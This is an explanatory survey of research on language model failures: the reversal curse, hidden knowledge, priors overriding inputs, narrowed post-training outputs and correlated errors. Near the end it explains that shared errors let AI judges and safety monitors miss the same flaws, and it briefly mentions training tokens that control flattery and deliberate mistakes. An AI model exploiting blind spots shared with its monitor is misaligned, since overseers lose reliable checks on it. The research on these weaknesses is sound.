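There are no tokens for a seahorse emoji, but a model can also fail to produce a name that it writes easily in other contexts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. It correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time.

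Far more text starts from Tom Cruise than from his mother, which could explain the celebrity results. Berglund and colleagues therefore also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, always with the name and description in the same order. When they reversed the order in the question, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, however, so the difficulty is specific to facts stored in the weights.

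A simple table of scores shows why learning a fact in one direction needn't teach it in the other. The table has a row for each possible context and a column for each possible answer. Training on "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" raises the score for the title in Hawthorne's row. The reverse question uses the score for Hawthorne in the title's row, which that training step doesn't change. A neural network shares weights across contexts, so it could in principle carry the fact across. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that in two simplified models, one of them a one-layer transformer, ordinary training that strengthens the weights from A to B leaves those from B to A largely unchanged.

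Wang and Sun offered a different explanation in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). They suspect that a network represents an entity one way when reading it as the subject of a sentence and another way when producing it as an answer, and so fails to bind the two representations. The explanations are compatible, since separate representations would be one reason a weight update helps in only one direction.

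If the order of prediction causes the problem, training in other orders should help, and it does. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and reduced the problem substantially. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that learns to fill in words hidden anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It was better than GPT-4o, a much larger model, at supplying the preceding line of a poem.

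Most chatbots still predict text from left to right, and the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found in recent models were especially common for reversed questions. Reasoning helps, presumably because it lets a model reach the answer without recalling it directly from the question. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk can list bands from Manchester, recall where each one first played, and stop at Oasis, but only if Oasis is on its list.

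### Answers a model can rank but not produce

Sometimes the right answer hardly ever gets that far. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares the knowledge that a model's outputs reveal with what researchers can read from its hidden states. For a question with several correct and incorrect candidate answers, they define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

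$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(b)]$$

Here $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ is the set of incorrect ones and $S$ is the scoring method. Suppose there is one correct answer and four incorrect ones. If the model's probabilities rank the correct answer third, it ranks above two of the four incorrect ones and $K$ is 0.5. If another method ranks it first, $K$ is 1.

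Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They scored the answers externally, using the probabilities the model assigned, and internally, using a probe (a small classifier) trained to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by the model's hidden states. The internal scores were better in all three models, by 40% on average. The researchers call this difference hidden knowledge.

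In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If an answer had a 0.3% chance of appearing on each attempt, there would be only about a 5% chance of never seeing it in 1,000, so the model probably gave these answers an even lower probability. Drawing more samples and picking the best one is a common way to improve a model's accuracy, but it can't help much when the correct answer almost never appears.

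How much of this is knowledge in the ordinary sense is debatable. A probe needs labelled examples, and it may pick up signs of a correct answer that the model doesn't use. It also scores an answer that someone has supplied, and recognising a name is easier than recalling it. Because the gap is large, it is still risky to conclude from a model's answers alone, even a thousand of them, that the model doesn't encode the fact.

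### Training new words

If a model has a concept but no convenient word for it, researchers can add one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued for this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), because human words may not match the concepts models use. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train only that token's vector, using examples that show the concept.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They used new words to control features of a model's answers, such as length, flattery and deliberate mistakes, and asked the model what the words meant. To check a definition, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Some definitions passed this test although they made little sense to human readers. The researchers call such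 expressions machine-only synonyms. Judging a model's explanation by how sensible it sounds can therefore be misleading.

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained new words from definitions instead of examples. They had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with a new token. They then adjusted only that token's vector, keeping the rest of Llama 3.1 8B frozen, until the model predicted the paragraphs as well as possible. An earlier experiment showed that a single vector trained on one text can make a model reproduce that text word for word. A single vector can't store many definitions that start differently, so it should capture what they have in common.

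They tested the token on 1,000 trivia questions, with a system prompt that told the model either to generate the new token's concept or not to generate it:

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| generate the new token | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| don't generate the new token | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
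| don't generate "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| full definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

The new token acquired some of the intended meaning, because asking for it and forbidding it had opposite effects on hallucinations. Forbidding it made the model answer less often but no more reliably, because correct and false answers fell in roughly equal proportion. This suggests that the model couldn't distinguish them in advance, even with a word for the error.

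The ordinary word worked about as well (fourth row of the table). Llama already had a word for hallucinations, so this experiment tested whether definitions can produce a working token, and could hardly show a benefit from naming a concept that had no word. A second experiment used a less familiar concept, "recasting", in which a language teacher corrects pupils by repeating their sentences without the mistakes. Sastre and Rosá tested it with 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained errors. The token's effect was again in the intended direction. It also interfered less with other instructions, such as asking a follow-up question, than putting all the definitions in the prompt did.

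Concepts that are truly new to the model were tested only in a qualitative study, which used an invented "Austral Tower" alongside the Eiffel Tower. A new input vector lets a user refer to a concept when writing to the model, but for the model to use the new word in its own answers, the output layer also needs a trained vector for it.

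## When learned expectations override the input

A model may represent a concept, have words for it and receive it in the prompt, yet still answer with something more familiar. This is sometimes the right response, and Bayes' rule gives the conditions under which it is.

Suppose an archivist is copying out an old handwritten letter and reaches the sentence "Because of this, their names were changed for security reasons". The fifth letter of "changed" looks more like a *t*, which would make the word "chanted". Say that in this sentence "changed" is 1,000 times likelier than "chanted" before anyone examines the ink, and that the ink favours "chanted" by 100 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

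$$\frac{p(\text{changed} \mid \text{ink})}{p(\text{chanted} \mid \text{ink})} = \frac{p(\text{changed})}{p(\text{chanted})} \times \frac{p(\text{ink} \mid \text{changed})}{p(\text{ink} \mid \text{chanted})} = 1000 \times \frac{1}{100} = 10$$

The odds favor "changed" by 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. This is sensible if the handwriting is messy, since slips of the pen are more common than people chanting names for security reasons.

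If the letter is a cleanly printed *t*, it might favour "chanted" by a million to one, and the same calculation gives odds of 1,000 to 1 for "chanted". An archivist who still writes "changed" has given the evidence too little weight.

### Ciphers with unlikely answers

The sentence comes from an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who had GPT-4 decode it from rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 wrote "changed" where the right answer was "chanted". In rot-13 "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq", so the input was unambiguous. On sentences like this, in which one unlikely word replaced an ordinary one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary word more often than they gave the right answer.

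McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The best output is the one with the highest value of

$$p(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; p(\text{output})$$

Only one sentence fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should be zero for every other sentence, and the prior $p(\text{output})$ shouldn't matter. But a neural network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so a very common sentence can score higher than the correct one. The less practice a model has had with a task, the less precise its estimate of the first factor, and the more the prior affects the output. In one extreme case, GPT-4 was asked to decode a sentence about a university professor from rot-10, a rare cipher, and produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

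To test this explanation, they ran five models of 2023 and 2024 on 11 tasks and varied three things separately: how probable the answer was, how probable the input was, and how common the task was. The likely sentences came from a news site. For the less likely ones, a program replaced some of the words, and for the least likely it also shuffled them. Some of GPT-4's results:

| What varied | Task | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
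|---|---|---|---|
| answer | decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| answer | reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| answer | swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| input | encode into rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| task | translate into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks. The main exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can't work out from a name and must have learned from its training data.

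The models' accuracy depended heavily on how common the task was. Rot-13 is over 100 times more common online than rot-12, which is no more complicated. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but less than 3% with any other shift. A person who knows the method can use it for any shift, so GPT-4 had evidently learned something narrower than the general method. Claude 3, however, did well on some of the rare shifts. Results for arithmetic were similar. Three of the models were reasonably good at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poor at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

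### What reasoning training changed

All five of those models answered almost immediately. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

With o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, a rare task that the earlier models were bad at. But scores this close to perfect can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list started with *i*, o1 was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at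 decoding rot-13 than rot-12 when the answers were unlikely sentences.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On rot-13, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. It used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

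Newer models get nearly perfect scores on some related tasks. In one check, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had six models count letters 500 times each, a task that was notoriously hard for earlier models. They were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The check used only five questions and didn't compare likely answers with unlikely ones, so it can't show whether the probability effect is gone.

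### Familiar puzzles with the difficulty removed

Researchers can also set a prior against the input by altering something the model has probably memorised. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, was an early source of such tests. McKenzie and colleagues published its results in 2023. In one winning task, models were told to write a quotation ending in "heavy" and given the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". In another, they were told to redefine π as 462 and give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer "fonder" and 3. As McCoy and colleagues note, Wu and colleagues similarly found that models were worse at working out what Python code does when told that Python numbers list items from one instead of zero.

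Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, did this with 97 well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The chameleons can never all end up the same colour. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two groups and adds two to the third, so the three group sizes always have different remainders when divided by 3. If all the chameleons matched, two groups would be empty and have the same remainder.

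The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Now the purple and yellow ones can simply pair off, and all 47 end up maroon. The edit changes two characters and makes the puzzle trivial, but every model did worse on such versions than on the originals:

| Model | Original puzzles | Trivial versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% |
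| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

To check that the models could do the easy reasoning, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a different setting, such as football fans who convert each other instead of chameleons. Every model did better on these. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66% and o3 from 75% to 80%. So the resemblance to the famous puzzle caused some of the errors. On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to the original puzzle's.

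Models from 2026 show the same problem with riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick.

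Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle to see whether it could recite the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that memory of the original causes the errors.

It is weaker evidence of how well these models can reason, because they answered without extended reasoning and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most of the altered riddles as ordinary questions. Some of the altered riddles, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", are also odd enough that a person might suspect a trick.

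More reasoning doesn't always help with altered puzzles. In the original Fibonacci puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows each month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so the population never changes. A model without reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model concluded that the literal meaning was too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual Fibonacci growth.

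### Animals with an extra leg

The most dramatic failures involve pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used image generators to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They also altered shoe and car logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar images. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which all correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images.

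Average accuracy was 2.1% on the altered animals. Across all seven kinds of image it was 17.1%, and 75.7% of answers matched what the unaltered image would have shown. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.1%, so the familiar surroundings seem to trigger the familiar answer. Asking the models to double-check hardly helped. GPT-5 and Grok 4 made similar errors.

The effect depends on what the image shows. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original images but only 15.1% on altered ones, and nearly all its errors on the altered images matched the usual count. With industrial images, it did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), perhaps because its learned expectations about them were weaker.

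A model could also miscount because it doesn't see the parts clearly. To reduce this problem, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly small numbers of clearly visible parts, such as a rabbit with four ears, in 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. By majority vote, people who saw each picture for a few seconds scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Sixteen models, mostly with reasoning switched off, averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The best model on altered pictures, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, scored 64.6%.

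The rise from 2% to about 50% between the two studies does not measure progress, because the pictures differ and the later study offered four possible answers, so guessing alone would give 25%. Models gave the usual number more often when the researchers removed a part (about two-thirds of the time) than when they added one or more (22–36%).

Good Bayesian reasoning seems to be only a partial explanation for these answers. A picture that appears to show a five-legged dog is more likely to be a confusing photo of a normal dog, and someone who types a famous riddle with one word wrong has probably made a slip. But if that were the whole explanation, telling the models what to expect should fix the problem. When Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw, accuracy rose by only 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8%. Reasoning helped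 about as little, adding 3.8 points on average in the four open models they tried it with.

### Recalled and supplied answers inside the network

If the prompt contains one answer and the model's weights favour another, the two compete to determine the output. Attention, the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, is central to this competition. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head divides its attention weight among the earlier tokens and copies more information from those with more weight.

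In 2023 Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-2 and Pythia models prompts that misstated a country's capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. Some attention heads raised the score of the memorised answer, Warsaw, and others raised the score of London. Strengthening or weakening a single head could make the model give the answer from the prompt 88% of the time. How often the country appeared in the training text strongly affected which answer the model gave.

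This kind of competition can closely resemble Bayes' rule, because softmax turns sums of scores into products of probabilities. Suppose memory adds 6.9 to the score of "changed", and the input adds 4.6 to the score of "chanted". The difference is 2.3, and $e^{2.3}$ is about 10, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of "changed", as in the archivist's case. But the size of each contribution need not match the strength of the evidence. If the input adds 4.6 when it should add 13.8, the model will treat a clear *t* like a smudged one.

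The picture studies also suggest that models don't fully use the evidence they have. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the part of the model that processes images, and the probe identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues measured two models' attention to the parts they had to count. When the answer was right, this attention was 35% higher in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% higher in Gemma 3 4B.

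They then increased this attention artificially. Adding $\log 2$ to a token's attention score doubles its weight before the head rescales all the weights to sum to one, so a region with 10% of the attention would end up with 18%. Across 14 models, changes of this sort in a small share of heads raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.3 points, even when the researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model. That closes less than a tenth of the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. Most of the competition probably happens elsewhere, perhaps in how later layers use the information from the attention heads.

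### A first guess that keeps returning

Reasoning models can reach the right answer and then keep rechecking it. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces some of this rechecking to the answer the model would have given without reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's immediate guess for the number of *r*'s in "strawberry" is two. When it reasons, it counts three, then writes "Wait" and starts again.

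Dang and colleagues found these guesses by making three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning first. They then let the models reason normally and measured how far the guesses were from the final answer. The guesses were often wrong. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, R1's immediate answers were right 3.3% of the time, compared with 76.7% after reasoning.

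Each set of questions was split in half by how much the guesses and the final answer disagreed. In the main results, the reasoning was 21–43% longer in the half with more disagreement. The models took about equally long to reach their first answer in both halves, and the additional text came afterwards, when they were rechecking. This suggests that the difference did not arise simply because harder questions produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning.

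This is only a correlation, so Dang and colleagues tried two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached an answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31–53%, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. (On the 2025 AIME it rose from 36.7% to 46.7%, but that is only three more of the 30 problems.) The reasoning could have shortened simply because the model had less to check against, but it shortened more where guess and answer disagreed. The difference in length between the two halves of the letter-counting questions shrank from 31.5% to 15.2%.

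The second intervention is more convincing because it changes the guess itself. Dang and colleagues trained the model on statements that gave wrong letter counts for 500 words it had guessed well. Its reasoning about those words averaged 455 tokens, compared with 356 after training on wrong statements about other words. For words it had guessed badly, training on the correct counts reduced the average from 601 tokens to 412. A wrong expectation therefore causes longer reasoning, at least on this simple task.

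When the model wrote a word like "Wait", its attention to the question was more than four times as high as during the rest of its reasoning, and this renewed attention may bring back the first guess. Four existing methods for shortening a model's reasoning did shorten it, but three left a difference of about 30% or more between the two halves, and the fourth reduced it only to 27%.

### A lasting trace or a passing weakness

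McCoy and colleagues think the effect of probability is a lasting result of next-token training, and that reasoning training may reduce the effect without removing it. The opposing view is that the effect is a weakness of early models that reasoning and scale will eliminate.

The evidence on final answers to text problems increasingly supports the second view. Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap between o1's performance on common and rare tasks, and it brought letter-counting accuracy close to 100%. On the trivial puzzles, o3 lost 13 points, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 62. GPT-4 scored 13% on unlikely cipher texts, but it would be a mistake to predict from this that current models will fail at such tasks, particularly when they can run code.

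But the learned expectations haven't gone away. They still appear in immediate answers, as with the altered riddles of 2026, and in the extra reasoning models need when the right answer is unlikely. This matters because many applications switch reasoning off to save time and money.

Increasing a model's size seems to be a less reliable remedy than reasoning. On Alzahrani and colleagues' pictures, larger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family, but in the Gemma 3 family they did worse. Vo and colleagues found the same reversal in two other families. A larger model can detect more detail, but it has also memorised more riddles and has a stronger learned expectation that dogs have four legs.

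Reasoning probably works best when a model can copy the input into its own text piece by piece. Once it has written S-T-R-A-W, each step is easy and the evidence for it is overwhelming. A picture is harder to break up this way. If the model has already described the animal as a normal dog, further reasoning starts from the wrong description. Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini became more accurate the longer it spent cropping and enlarging images with software tools, which supply new evidence. But it used the tools on only 30% of the questions, so its overall accuracy rose by two points.

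It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from next-token training. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely text. Reasoning training may add other expectations. If a model has been trained on thousands of difficult puzzles, that training supports the expectation that a puzzle about rabbits is difficult too.

A good test would be to repeat the cipher experiments on a current reasoning model, with messages long enough that it still makes some mistakes. If the model were equally accurate on likely and unlikely sentences, and its reasoning were equally long for both, that would be strong evidence against a lasting trace.

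## How post-training narrows a model's answers

A base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained, tends to give varied answers to an open-ended request because its training text contained varied answers. Post-training often narrows this range. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged.

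### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

In preference alignment, developers train the model to produce responses with a high reward, a number that estimates how much raters would like a response. Training on reward alone could push the model towards strange text that happens to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

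Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the new model's probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of response probabilities, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute this formula into the objective, which then equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far $\pi$ is from $\pi^*$. That distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

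Suppose a base model tells three equally funny coffee jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If raters cared only about how funny the jokes were, the rewards would be equal and the percentages would stay the same. But suppose raters also like familiar text a little, which adds 0.1 times the logarithm of a joke's base probability to its reward. In the standard model of ratings, the chance that a rater prefers one response to another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, with the same function $\sigma$ as in the formula for academic references. Raters would then choose the most common joke over the rarest only 52% of the time, yet the effect on the model can be large:

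| Model | Common joke | Middle joke | Rare joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| β = 0.1 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| β = 0.02 | 95.2% | 4.4% | 0.4% |

If the weight on familiarity is $\alpha$ and the responses are otherwise equally good, the optimal policy raises each base probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales.

Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias. *Verbalized Sampling* tests for it using 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find the response with the higher base-model probability more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. This result fits a long line of psychological research on why people like things that are familiar and easy to process.

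However, equally correct responses can differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be good judgement. The estimates also use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so we can't put 0.57 directly into the formula. Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it.

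### Counting the options at each step

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure narrowing with the branching factor, the effective number of options a model has for each token:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right)$$

The entropy $H$ is the average surprisal of responses that the model generates, and $N$ is their length in tokens. A model that always splits its probability evenly among four tokens has a branching factor of 4. One that always splits it 80% to 20% between two tokens has a branching factor of 1.65.

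In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the post-trained versions. The gap was often largest at the start of a response, where post-training could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. These differences compound with each token, so over ten tokens a branching factor of 3 is equivalent to 59,049 equally likely continuations, while a factor of 1.2 is equivalent to about six.

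The branching factor also tends to fall over the course of a response, even in base models and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the opening of a model's response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. This happened in both base and post-trained models, so the decline comes largely from the model conditioning on what it has already written. Post-training lowers the branching factor overall and makes the early decline steeper.

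Yang and colleagues suspect that openings such as "Sure" already narrow a base model's answers, and that post-training makes the model use those openings. They had a base model write responses, with a smaller chat model supplying a word whenever the base model had no clear favorite. The branching factor fell quickly after a few such words. This supports their idea, but the chat model's words were inserted exactly where the base model had the most options, which may explain some of the drop.

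### The examples matter as well as the method

Studies differ on which stage of post-training narrows a model most. Yang and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced the branching factor of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 42.3% and preference alignment by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 14.9% and 25.6%.

Differences in the training examples may explain some of this. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three lines of models built from the same Olmo 3 base. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

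| Line | Instruction tuning | Preference alignment | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and kept more variety at that stage, but lost more variety during preference alignment. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data sources, because developers built Instruct by further training the already narrowed Think model.

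Supervised training on examples doesn't necessarily narrow a model's answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it sometimes made the answers more varied than the data they were meant to match.

On story prompts, Olmo 3 Think's answers were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting different words would have missed much of this change.

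### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether using several companies' chatbots gives more varied answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They then converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists to get similarity scores. Responses with the same meaning score close to 1.

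Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired responses had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that most of those pairs answer different questions, so they would differ no matter how varied the models were. A better baseline is pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that such pairs had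 a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Among all of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do converge, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models involved a river. Human writers might often choose a river too, since people have compared time to one since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most had come from chatbots.

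### Shared mistakes and AI judges

Models could agree on a correct answer because it is correct, so agreement on wrong answers is more revealing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company.

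Random choice is a weak baseline here because exam writers include tempting wrong answers, so students would also agree more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for the same answer. Both problems could matter more as models improve, because the questions they still miss may be the ones with tempting wrong answers or a faulty key.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy with this measure:

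$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models would agree if each picked options according to its probabilities, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 75%, $\kappa$ is 0.28. Among 130 models, $\kappa$ rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

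Shared mistakes are a problem when one model grades another. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A weaker model also gets those 20 wrong, giving the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of them, and gets another 20 wrong as well. The judge will mark those 12 as correct and give the weaker model 72 points instead of 60. It will also penalise a better model for correctly answering questions that the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects in real models.

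In a study by Goel and colleagues, all nine judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. Goel and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish cause.

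*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that using more judges helps less than one would expect from their number. If the errors of ten equally good judges have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging the scores of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent judges. Shared errors are also a concern when developers use one model to monitor another for dangerous behaviour, because the monitor adds little if both models overlook the same security flaw.

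### Where the similarity comes from

Models may resemble each other because they learned from much of the same web text. Their developers may also have used the same post-training examples, hired raters with similar tastes, or trained on other companies' outputs. Jiang and colleagues leave open which of these causes are responsible, since most companies keep their training data private.

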